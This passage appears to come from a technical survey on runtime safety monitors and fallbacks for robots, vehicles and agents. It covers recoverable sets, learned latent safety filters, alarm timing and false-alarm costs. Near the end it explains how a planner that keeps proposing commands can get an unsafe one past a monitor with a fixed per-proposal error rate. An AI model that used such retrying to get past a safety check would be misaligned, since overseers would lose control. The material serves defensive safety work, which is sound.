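Small errors in the model cause prediction errors that grow over time. If the vehicle's acceleration differs from the model's by 0.1 m/s², the predicted position is off by 5 cm after one second, 80 cm after 4 seconds and 5 m after 10 seconds. In an unstable system, such as a balancing pole, errors can grow exponentially. An error that doubles every 0.2 seconds is 32 times as large after one second and about 1,000 times as large after two. Hobbs and colleagues call this sensitivity the main drawback of relying on long simulations.

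A backup plan stored as a fixed list of commands can't correct deviations. In the test with seven robots, each robot's speed was uncertain by up to 0.1 units per second, so its position could drift by up to 0.36 units over twelve steps of 0.3 seconds. If the plan is stored as a path, a controller can measure deviations and steer back. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) surrounds the path with a tube of states that this controller can keep the system within, and requires the whole tube to be safe. The tube then doesn't have to keep widening throughout the prediction, but the system is only guaranteed to stay inside it if disturbances stay within the assumed limit.

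A simulation can also miss a violation that occurs between the points it checks. The F-16s in the case study fly at 807 feet per second. If two of them approached head-on and the monitor checked their distance once a second, it could find them 807 feet apart both before and after they met. More generally, if two vehicles approach each other at no more than s and the checks are τ seconds apart, their distance between checks can be up to sτ/2 less than at the nearest check. For these aircraft, checking every tenth of a second would require an extra margin of about 81 feet. Adding the margin to the required distance prevents these misses but makes some aborts happen earlier.

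A moving obstacle can make a correct plan useless after the monitor has stored it. Suppose that just before the 4-second check, a person steps into the gate vehicle's path 12 m from its starting point. The vehicle is 4 m away and needs 8 m to stop, so even if it follows the stored plan, it hits the person at 2.8 m/s. The check at 3.5 seconds was correct for an empty road. To prevent the collision, that check would have had to account for everywhere a person standing nearby could reach while the vehicle braked. Nyberg and colleagues make the problem manageable by assuming that hidden road users obey traffic rules, so their guarantee doesn't cover anyone who breaks those rules. According to the review of contingency planning, the fail-safe manoeuvre may itself cause a collision when others don't comply.

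The monitor should therefore retest the stored plan against new observations at every check, even while the system is carrying it out. *AutoAgent0* does something similar with its recovery manoeuvres, and fixes each trajectory to positions in the world so that a manoeuvre with several stages doesn't restart at every control step. A stored plan that still passed the test would be a better last resort than *AutoAgent0*'s unverified braking. If the stored plan fails, the induction proof no longer applies, and the system can only choose the action likely to do the least harm.

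## Recoverable sets from learned models

The reliability of a stored plan depends on the simulation used to test it, and the simulations so far have mostly used equations of motion written by engineers. Nobody can write such equations for candy sliding out of an open bag. A neural network trained on recordings can predict the motion instead, and the algorithms for computing recoverable sets can use its predictions. The resulting set is recoverable in the model, but whether it is recoverable in reality depends on how large the model's errors can be.

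### Allowing for model error

Suppose a trained network predicts that full braking decelerates the gate vehicle at 1 m/s². At 8 m from the gate, the computed set includes speeds up to 4 m/s. If the real brakes may deliver only 80% of the predicted deceleration, the stopping distance can be as long as v²/1.6, and the highest safe speed falls to √(1.6 × 8), or about 3.58 m/s. With this weaker braking, a vehicle moving at 3.8 m/s needs about 9 m to stop, so it hits the gate even though it is inside the computed set.

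The general remedy is to bound the error. Let f̂(x, u) be the network's prediction of the next state. The real next state is

f̂(x, u) + e, where the size of e is at most ε.

The designer treats the model error e as a disturbance and keeps a state only if some action works for every e within the bound ε. The result holds in the worst case, for every real system that stays within ε of the network. Hsu and colleagues point out that a large enough bound always exists. In the extreme case, the model allows any next state, so it is never wrong but is useless for finding recoverable states.

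A useful bound has to come from tests. Suppose that in 100 test stops, the weakest braking was 0.8 of the predicted value. If the next stop comes from the same distribution as the tests, each of the 101 stops is equally likely to be the weakest, so the chance that the next one falls below 0.8 is at most 1/101, or about 1%. This is a simple case of conformal prediction, which turns held-out data into a probability bound without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. The bound does not cover icy roads if all the tests were on dry ones.

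To get a worst-case bound from tests, the designer also has to know how quickly the error can change between tested states. This approach is feasible with two state variables, but with hundreds, covering the state space would take too many tests.

### Dividing a network's states into cells

The deletion algorithm can handle a neural network if software can bound the network's output over a whole cell of states. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) does this with convex relaxation, which encloses the network's functions in simpler shapes. For example, many networks use the function max(0, x), which lies between 0 and (x + 1)/2 for inputs between −1 and 1. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but these bounds allow anything up to 0.5. Carrying such bounds through all the layers gives a region that contains every successor of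 the cell, plus some states that the network would never predict.

The extra successors make the result conservative but not unsafe. A cell stays in the set only if some action leads to remaining cells in every listed case, so adding an impossible case can remove a cell but never add one. The designer enlarges each region by ε to cover the network's error.

If the grid cells are too coarse, the algorithm may find no moving state recoverable. With exact brakes and cells 1 m long and 1 m/s wide, plus separate cells for a vehicle at rest, it accepted speeds between 3 and 4 m/s at 10 m or more, because one second of full braking always took the vehicle to a lower speed range. If the brakes may deliver only 0.8 m/s², a vehicle at 4 m/s may still be moving at 3.2 m/s one second later, which is in the same range. The algorithm must then assume that it could be moving at 4 m/s again, so in its calculation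 the vehicle may never slow down. The same happens in every speed range, so the algorithm deletes every moving state.

Cells 0.5 m/s wide solve the problem, because each second of braking then lowers the vehicle's speed by at least one cell. But the algorithm accepts speeds between 3.5 and 4 m/s only at distances of 20 m or more, although the vehicle can stop within 10 m even with the weak brakes. Adams and colleagues refine their cells adaptively to keep the computation manageable, and they obtained useful guarantees for networks with up to five hidden layers and hundreds of neurons per layer.

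Their networks include random noise, so the finite model is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound. On the ten-cell track, a vehicle at speed 1 with 2 cells left crashes only if its brakes fail twice in a row. If the designer knows only that the brakes fail on 5% to 15% of steps, the guaranteed probability of stopping is 1 − 0.15², or about 97.8%. This kind of guarantee gives a minimum probability of success under the model's noise, and it holds for any transition probabilities within the intervals. It applies to the trained network, and extending it to the real system also requires a bound on the network's error.

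Engineers can also build the finite model without a network. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (2024) describes methods that construct it directly from recorded trajectories of a system whose equations are unknown.

### Neural value functions

Each added state variable multiplies the number of grid cells, whether the model is a network or an equation. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) avoids the grid by training a network to represent the value function V of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Training measures how far the network's output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states and times, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation, so it needs no solved examples. The computation required depends on how complicated the recoverable set is rather than directly on the number of variables. Standard grids become impractical beyond about five variables,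 but Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated the method on a nine-variable problem with several vehicles and a ten-variable problem with a narrow passage.

A small violation of the equation can still put unsafe states in the set. Suppose the network learns d − 0.4v² for the gate vehicle instead of d − v²/2. Under full braking, the correct function stays constant, but the learned one falls at a rate of 0.2v. At 8 m from the gate, the learned set includes speeds up to 4.47 m/s. The vehicle needs 10 m to stop from that speed, so it overshoots the gate by 2 m. This equals the total violation over the braking path, 0.2 × 10 = 2 m.

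Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, proved that if a smooth enough solution exists, the network converges to the true solution everywhere as the training loss goes to zero. Real training stops before the loss reaches zero, and many value functions have kinks, for instance where swerving left and swerving right are equally good.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses formal verification to prove that an imperfect network's violation stays below a limit throughout the region of interest. The designer can use this limit to bound the worst-case error in V and shrink the set accordingly. In the example, the error is at most 2 m at speeds up to 4.47 m/s. Keeping only states with a learned value of at least 2 m lowers the speed limit at 8 m to 3.87 m/s, which is safe. The proof relies on the designer's equations of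 motion, so it would not hold if the brakes were weaker than those equations assume.

Sampling is easier than verification and gives a weaker result. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct DeepReach's set with an error bound and propose estimating that bound from random scenarios. In a simple version, engineers draw N states at random, simulate the learned fallback from each, and raise the threshold on V until every state that led to a failure lies outside the set. With N = 688, they can be 99.9% confident that at most 1% of states drawn the same way are both accepted and unsafe, because 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is just below 0.001. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) adds conformal prediction as another way to get a probabilistically safe set.

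That 1% applies to states drawn from the distribution the engineers sampled. A fast option may spend much of its time near the set's boundary, where the network's errors are most likely to matter, so it could fail far more often.

### Safety filters that work from camera images

DeepReach still needs equations and a list of state variables. A latent safety filter needs neither. It uses a world model, which is a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers z, called a latent, and predicts how an action will change it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, add a classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, that is negative when a failure is visible. They then use reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions to find

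V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted latent after action a. The minimum makes V remember the worst moment ahead. The same training produces a fallback policy that tries to keep V high. During operation, the monitor predicts the result of each proposed action, and the fallback takes over if V would drop to a chosen threshold.

The discount factor γ helps training converge, but it also gives distant failures less weight. Suppose ℓ is 1 until an unavoidable failure n steps ahead, where it becomes −1. Then V = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, V is still positive if the unavoidable failure is 69 or more steps away. A threshold above zero detects such failures earlier but doesn't remove the effect.

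Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car, where they could compare it with an exact solution. The image-based monitor wrongly classified only 0.3% of states as safe. The fallback was less reliable, avoiding the obstacle from 240 of 250 states in which the exact controller could avoid it. The fallback can therefore fail even when the monitor correctly classifies a state as recoverable.

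In a simulated manipulation task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one unsafe run, the filter predicted from step 14 that the blocks would fall, though the fall was not visible until step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20%, and the robot completed the task in all the other runs.

They also tested the filter on a real arm that picked up an open bag of candy. The arm's policy had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. It spilled candy in 73% of 15 runs without the filter and 26% of 15 runs with it, and three of the four spills with the filter involved a single piece. Four failures in 15 runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 8% to 55%, so it is clearer that the filter helps than how much it helps. The filter did not interfere with a better policy, which spilled one piece in 15 runs both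 with and without it.

Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. The filter still worked when they changed the colour of the candy bag, but it failed to prevent spills from two stiffer kinds of bag holding different candy. They suspect that the model recognised these bags as similar but had not learned how they move.

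Later designs make the failure set adjustable. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid with an image, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) conditions the filter on language. The latter also considers two ways to intervene. The robot can carry out the fallback's action, or it can sample several safe actions and choose the one closest to the original policy's action.

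### Detecting that the world model is wrong

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model whose training data never showed a car entering a certain forbidden region. When the model simulated the car driving in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside the region. A filter trained on such predictions learns to classify the region as safe.

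UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent and treats strong disagreement among them as a failure. The fallback therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block out of a stack, the robot failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe intervened in about 38% of steps instead of 7%, and the share of runs that timed out rose from 1% to 8%.

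Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the disagreement threshold. They calibrate it on familiar trajectories, so the guarantee limits how often the filter flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses a dangerous one. They present the guarantee as covering only one component of the filter.

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. In Cao and Bansal's *When World Models Lie* (2026), a simulated car entered a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's networks hardly disagreed, and the car crashed. A filter called ACoFi also failed, because it checked the value function against a target computed from the same kind of learned values.

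Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the latent that the encoder infers from the next image. They use recent errors to calculate a radius around the next prediction, then take the lowest value of V within that radius. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, so the radius expanded and the fallback steered the car away in time. In a test on a real arm that had to tip a tomato into a bin, they fed the filters outdated images, and the new method rescued at least twice as many failing runs as any other. It took about 40 ms per step, roughly twice as long as the other filters but fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

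Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for a simulated arm, the limit is 30% of the steps plus 17 more, or 47 steps in a run of 100. This limit holds with 95% probability for trajectories like those used in calibration. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method does not guarantee safety.

The method also requires the model's error to be detectable while a safe abort is still possible. If the gate vehicle's brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the model may still predict its acceleration perfectly up to the point of no return. The error can then be detected only when the fallback brakes, which is too late to choose an earlier abort.

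### When safe and unsafe states share a latent

World models are trained to predict, and a model can predict its latent state perfectly even when its encoder discards something important, such as a small obstacle. If a safe and an unsafe state have the same latent, the filter must treat them alike.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes two margins that a proof about the latent needs before it applies to the real system. One covers error in the predicted motion, and the other covers differences between states that share a latent. Suppose the gate vehicle's encoder gives the same latent to distances of 8 m and 9 m, and the proof uses 9 m. The second margin is then 1 m, because the real distance may be only 8 m. Calculating these margins requires the true state, which recordings from a real robot usually don't contain.

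Mootz and colleagues therefore measure the problem from labelled data. They group similar latents and actions into cells and compute the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse an unsafe action only by refusing its whole cell, so to accept none of the recorded unsafe actions it must refuse at least this share of the safe ones.

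The test used a ball in a simulated maze with a block at a random position, visible only to the camera. An action counted as unsafe if the ball hit something during the action or the braking that followed, so the labels describe the brake's recoverable set. The filters used trained classifiers, which can make different decisions within a cell. Conformal calibration set each threshold so that the filter would accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

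| Latent used by the filter | Safe actions in mixed cells | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the danger | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The world model's latent no longer encoded the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, its filter never gave the right answer for both scenes in a pair. The filter still met the 2% target on average, despite a much higher failure rate for the block, because most unsafe actions involved walls, which it could handle.

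With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter. Collisions with walls fell from 37% of runs to 6%, and collisions with the block fell from 11% to 1%. The 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the calibration data, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to a planner's actions for future work. The limit also applies to each unsafe proposal separately, so the risk adds up if an option makes several.

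### Learned recovery policies

Learned fallbacks are older than latent filters. *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a reset policy alongside the task policy. The reset policy tries to return the robot to its starting conditions, and a learned value function estimates how well it would do this from each state. If a proposed action would make this estimate too low, the robot aborts the task and resets. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses recorded constraint violations to estimate the probability of a future one, and a separate recovery policy takes over when the estimate is too high.

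Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with a similar risk estimate in the task with three blocks. With a risk threshold of 0.1, the robot failed in 28% of runs. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced failures only to 22% and left the task unfinished in 70% of runs. The designer could not use the estimate to choose a sensible level of risk, even though it looked like a probability.

A program can check that a barrier certificate satisfies its conditions at every state in a region. A learned estimate only approximates the results at states in the training data, and it may be badly wrong elsewhere. Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes the errors worse, because this favors overestimates. If 16 actions are all 80% safe, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest estimate will average about 89%. Training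 the recovery policy further also changes the states from which it works, so old estimates no longer describe it.

An estimate may also indicate danger without identifying a safer action. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested policies that turn images and instructions into short chunks of robot commands. Learned critics predicted which chunks would cause a violation, such as knocking an object aside. Across all situations, the chance that a critic rated a random unsafe chunk as more dangerous than a random safe one was between 0.78 and 0.86, where guessing gives 0.5. For chunks proposed in the same situation, it was about 0.55. A critic that was given the situation but not the proposed chunk did as well across all situations as the best of the others, which suggests that the critics had mainly learned to recognise dangerous situations.

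An exact copy of the simulator could make the comparison. It raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on two sets of benchmark tasks. In over 40% of the cases where the proposed chunk was unsafe, all 64 alternatives from the policy were unsafe too, so the robot also needed fallbacks, in this case two short lifting motions. Trying only these fallbacks achieved most of the gain, but the simulator still had to establish that lifting was safer than continuing. On the test computer, checking a single safe chunk took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds on average, longer than the quarter of a second for which the robot acted between decisions. When the simulator predicted that the proposed chunk was unsafe, the full method, which also simulated the policy's other proposals, took 5 to 8 seconds. On one set of tasks, a typical error of about 3 mm in object positions eliminated 70% of the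 gain.

### Using learned and verified sets together

The strongest reason to use a learned set is that there may be no verified set for the same harm. A verified filter that models only the arm and obstacles will let the robot lift the bag by the wrong end, because a spill doesn't violate any of its requirements. Reducing spills from 73% to 26% is useful in a kitchen even without a proof. The same learned filter can also supervise different policies or a human operator, as Nakamura and colleagues showed.

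For a car, failure rates of 20% or more in the tested conditions would be unacceptable. The filter must also be trained on some failures to predict them, and people are unwilling to crash real cars to collect that data. The classifier, the monitor and the fallback all use the same latent, so if the encoder leaves an obstacle out of it, all three fail together. Simplex, by contrast, depends on keeping such shared faults away from the fallback.

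A designer can keep the benefits by treating the learned filter as part of the advanced controller in a Simplex system. The robot then carries out an action only if the verified monitor also accepts it, and otherwise the verified fallback takes over. The learned filter can trigger an earlier abort but can't delay a verified one, so the worst-case claim about collisions remains valid, while the claim about spills is still empirical. The verified fallback can itself cause a spill if it stops the arm too sharply. The designer has to decide in advance which harm matters more, or choose a gentler verified fallback and accept a smaller recoverable set.

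## When the monitor should trigger an abort

A robot arm that works from camera images often has no recoverable set for its monitor to check, or only a learned approximation of one. The monitor then usually estimates whether the current run is going to fail, and triggers an abort when the estimate crosses a threshold. To choose the threshold, the designer needs to know how late a response can come and still help, and how much is lost by stopping a run that was going well.

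### Late alarms and false alarms

The monitor can trip after the point of no return, when the fallback no longer works, which has the same effect as never tripping during a failing run. It can also trip during a run that would have succeeded. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor trip earlier but interrupts more good runs.

Researchers often compare monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But a monitor for the gate vehicle that raised its score only on impact would have an AUROC of 1, because every collision would score higher than every safe run, even though its alarms would come too late to prevent any collisions. AUROC also doesn't account for the abort threshold or the system's response to an alarm, so it doesn't show how many good runs the system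 would interrupt or what would happen to them.

A predictor can reach a high AUROC without detecting anything that goes wrong during a run, because the score can come from differences in difficulty between tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that fix software bugs. It recommends comparing runs of the same task and judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a metric that includes detection time and finds that robot monitors with similar detection rates raise alarms at different times.

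The harm from false alarms depends on how well the system handles interruption. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 on language-model agents. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to at most 38.5%, while another's hardly changed.

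Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and h the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × h,

which is positive only if p > h/(r + h). In a pilot test on simulated household tasks, interventions rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones, so they could help only if more than 82% of runs were failing anyway. About 89% were. In the full test, the best-supported improvement was from 5.8% to 8.6%.

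Making a monitor's failure probabilities more accurate may not help it decide when to abort. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) replayed agents' runs from the same point with different actions. When the failure score was above 0.7, intervening was the best choice in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. Recalibrating one monitor's scores cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not reduce the loss from choosing the wrong action, because two situations with the same risk can need different responses.

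### Measuring the last useful moment

For the gate vehicle, a formula gives the last moment at which braking works. For a robot handling objects, researchers can find the equivalent moment by replaying a run and intervening at different times. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale et al., 2026) did this with an arm that carries an object on a flat tray at full speed. The object can slide off, and stopping the arm abruptly can also throw it off.

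For each run in which the object fell, a binary search found the latest emergency stop that would have kept it on the tray. The search first tried a stop halfway through the time before the fall. It then tried a later stop if the object stayed on, or an earlier one if it fell, until a stop at one time step worked and a stop at the next did not. The search was applied to simulated runs and to a real arm, which had to repeat the same movement with the object reset each time.

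They counted an alarm after this moment as a false positive, even if the object fell. In simulation, 99.5% of their best monitor's alarms were correct and in time, and it caught 99.5% of failures. On the real arm, a version with a smaller network caught 98.5% of failures, and 94.4% of its alarms were correct and in time. The methods they compared it with flagged every run as a failure, so they caught every failure, but in simulation fewer than 40% of their alarms were correct.

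Shangguan and colleagues also divide the time of the alarm by the time of the last useful stop. They treat a ratio of 1 as ideal because the robot then completes as much work as possible. In the gate example, a monitor that trips at 4 seconds scores 4/4.24, or 0.94, but with a half-second delay before braking, that alarm is too late. A high ratio is desirable only if the measured stopping time includes every delay in the deployed system.

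The search also assumes that once it is too late to stop safely, it stays too late. An arm might pass through a fast turn, where an emergency stop would throw the object off, and then slow down enough for a stop to work again. In that case the search could find the start of the turn and miss the later chance to stop.

In Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, the response is a repair instead of a stop. The simulated robot carries out its commands in chunks, and a separate world model predicts how the camera images should change if the commands work. When the real images differ too much from the prediction, the robot's policy rewrites the rest of the chunk. The irreversibility time is the moment after which none of the repairs they tested could still complete the task. An alarm at time t, with a delay of δ before the new commands take effect, counts as timely if

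t ≥ onset of the deviation, and t + δ < irreversibility time.

With the threshold set to interrupt 5% of successful runs, the monitor raised timely alarms in 77.9% of the failures that Liu and colleagues caused by disturbing the robot or its objects. A version whose predictions ignored the robot's commands did so in 48.6%. The monitor raised timely alarms in 82% of cases with severe disturbances and 71% of cases with light ones, but at least one of the tested repairs could fix only 42% of the severe cases, compared with 90% of the light ones.

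Delay also made a correct alarm less useful. The robot completed 55.8% of disturbed tasks with no delay, 47.6% with the usual delay of 0.3 seconds, and 31.4% with a delay of one second. It completed 34.0% when it ignored the alarm and waited for the next chunk, so a repair delayed by one second was worse than no repair.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of a single repair by restoring the simulation to the moment of the first alarm and comparing the repair with continuing without it. The repair rescued 16.9% of runs that would have failed and ruined 2.8% of runs that would have succeeded. By the formula from Vasudev and colleagues, it raises the success rate if more than 2.8/(16.9 + 2.8), or about 14%, of the runs with an alarm would otherwise fail. A cruder repair, which did not match the new commands to those already under way, rescued 10.1% and ruined 8.9%. With the same alarms,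 it would raise the success rate only if more than about 47% of those runs would otherwise fail.

The 5% limit on interrupting successful runs is statistically guaranteed only for the first unnecessary alarm in a run, and only under conditions like those used for calibration. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures or the safety of the repair.

### The recoverability horizon

Testing a response at a single alarm time shows only whether it worked at that point. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested responses throughout each run of two vision-language-action policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. The tasks came from LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated object-handling tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, which adds variations such as sensor noise.

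They ran 1,562 episodes, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. They then resumed the simulation from these checkpoints, producing 128,340 branches. In some branches the policy continued, while in others the robot first carried out a fixed recovery script of 20 or 30 steps: it froze, lowered and released any object the gripper was closed on, moved back, and returned control to the policy. Every branch had to finish within the original limit of 220 steps, so a recovery attempted late had less time to succeed.

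Let Q(sₜ, a) be the probability of completing the task when the robot takes response a at checkpoint sₜ. The recoverability horizon is the latest checkpoint at which at least one available response has a high enough probability:

H = the largest t for which maxₐ Q(sₜ, a) ≥ τ.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues mainly used τ = 0.5. They started with 4 branches per response and ran 16 where the result was close. To avoid mistaking a few lucky branches for a real chance of recovery, they used a cautious estimate of the probability. Under their rule, meeting the 50% threshold takes three successes out of 4 branches, or ten out of 16.

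"Recoverable" here means likely to complete the task in time. A robot that stops safely without finishing the task counts as a failure, but for the gate vehicle, stopping safely would be a successful abort. The horizon also allows up to a 50% chance of failure, so it can't replace a recoverable set whose purpose is to prevent collisions.

The number of failed runs with at least one recoverable checkpoint depended heavily on the response:

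| Policy and condition | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT weakened by noise of 0.2 | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT weakened by noise of 0.3 | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first condition, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable with at least one of the two responses. The other 32 had no checkpoint from which either response was likely enough to succeed, so a perfectly timed alarm would probably not have saved them without a better response. In the failures where continuing could work, the median horizon was step 44 of 220. Among those where the robot dropped an object, the horizon came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so a monitor that waited for the drop would usually have triggered too late for the policy to recover by itself.

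The script worsened results in both weakened conditions. With π0.5, it left the number of recoverable failures unchanged but moved the median horizon earlier, from step 90 to step 70. The script takes time and may put down an object the robot was holding well, which could explain these losses.

A run can also become recoverable again after a period when it was not. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined 20 failures more closely, with 32 branches per response at every checkpoint. In 8 of them, the script's chance of success clearly rose again after falling. An alarm before the horizon can therefore still come when the script's chance of success is temporarily low, and the search in *PREFAIL* would be unreliable for a response like the script.

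When the policy simply continued, every monitor tested raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. The horizon often came so early that an alarm at a random time would also have been late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures. Late alarms therefore show that a monitor has poor timing only if they are more frequent than a random alarm's would be on the same runs.

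### How many false alarms are affordable

A robot can also respond to an alarm by abandoning the attempt, resetting the scene and starting again. This saves time if the attempt would have failed, but a false alarm wastes the work already done and requires a reset and another attempt, which may fail.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the cost of one reset to 1 and give each time step a cost c. Of all attempts, a share p fail. The monitor detects a share d of these at an average time t_d, and they would otherwise have lasted T_f steps. A failed attempt needs a reset whether or not the monitor stops it, so the average saving per attempt is

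p × d × c × (T_f − t_d).

The monitor also stops a share f of the attempts that would have succeeded. It does so at an average time t_fa, when they would otherwise have finished at T_s. Each of these false alarms adds a reset and the full expected cost C of completing the task from a fresh start, minus the steps the robot no longer takes. The average loss per attempt is

(1 − p) × f × [1 + C − c × (T_s − t_fa)].

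At the break-even point, the saving equals the loss, and C is the expected cost without a monitor. Solving for f gives the highest affordable false-alarm rate:

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × c × (T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c × (T_s − t_fa)].

An operator can calculate this from ordinary records of past runs, without restoring any simulator states.

One of the monitors tested tripped when the gripper had hardly moved for some time. On LIBERO-Plus, 13.7% of OpenVLA-OFT's attempts failed, and the monitor caught 87.9% of these failures, on average at step 133 of 220. A typical successful attempt was equivalent to a tenth of a reset. In 1,000 attempts, stopping failures early would save the equivalent of about 11 resets. Each false alarm would waste the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, so the monitor would save more than it wasted only if it stopped fewer than nine of the 863 successful attempts. The break-even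 false-alarm rate is 1.01%.

The monitor's threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate on new runs was 7.25%. The roughly 63 false alarms added 78 resets, while the monitor saved 11. Each completed task therefore required about 0.08 more resets than with no monitor, an increase of 28%. With π0.5, the monitor would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 0.45%, but the actual rate was 7.04%.

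Better detection alone would not have made aborting worthwhile. Even a detector that identified every failure at the first step would have needed a false-alarm rate no higher than 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5, depending on when the false alarms occurred. Aborting could save little because most attempts succeeded and a failed attempt wasted only about a fifth of what a reset required.

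None of the monitors clearly reduced costs in these two main conditions, although they scored better on the usual measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. One reason is that every failure in the study was a timeout at step 220. Failed runs were therefore always the longest, and a score that only counted elapsed time had a perfect AUROC. A clock that reset the robot at step 168 had almost the same cost as no monitor, and a lower cost than the monitor that watched the gripper.

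Intervening was more worthwhile when failures were common. In the weakened conditions, a monitor based on the policy's internal representations reduced penalties in three of six tests, with the largest gain where 34% of attempts failed. Using the recovery script, a gentler response than a full reset, cut the extra penalty from alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, though not enough to show a benefit in the main conditions. The arm in *PREFAIL* slowed down as its estimated risk rose, so a false alarm slowed it only a little. In one run that would have failed, the arm finished in 1.3 seconds instead of the planned 1.2, while moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8.

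This calculation includes time and resets but not injury or damage, and including them can reverse the conclusion. Suppose each failure with OpenVLA-OFT also did damage as bad as one extra reset. If every alarm on a failing run came in time to prevent that damage, the break-even false-alarm rate would rise from 1.01% to about 10.9%, and the monitor with 7.25% false alarms would be worth using. If only half of those alarms came in time, the break-even rate would be about 5.9%, and the monitor would not be worth using. For a failure that could kill someone, the break-even rate may be so high that false alarms hardly matter, provided that the alarms come in time and the abort itself is safe.

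### Testing many proposals

When a monitor rejects a command, the planner may propose something else and keep trying until the monitor accepts. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show how this weakens a test that looks reliable. Suppose the test wrongly accepts a bad proposal 5% of the time, every proposal is bad, and the errors are independent. The probability that it accepts at least one of k proposals is

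1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50. The planner doesn't have to be trying to deceive the monitor, because ordinary retrying has the same effect.

If a test wrongly accepts an unsafe proposal 5% of the time, its chance of accepting at least one over repeated proposals depends on how its errors are correlated. If it makes the same error on every proposal, the chance stays at 5% however often the planner tries. If the errors never coincide, the chance reaches 50% after 10 proposals and 100% after 20. Real tests usually fall in between, so the designer can't assume that the error rate for one proposal still holds after many. If all 64 alternatives to an unsafe chunk are unsafe, as often happened in Bolla's experiments, a test with independent 5% errors accepts at least one 96% of the time.

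The solution is to certify a set of commands before considering any proposal, and to limit the probability that the set contains any bad command. If that probability is at most 5%, the planner has at most a 5% chance of getting a bad command accepted at that check, however many commands it proposes. Wan and colleagues prove that no weaker condition gives this limit for every possible planner, because whenever the set contains a bad command, some planner will choose it.

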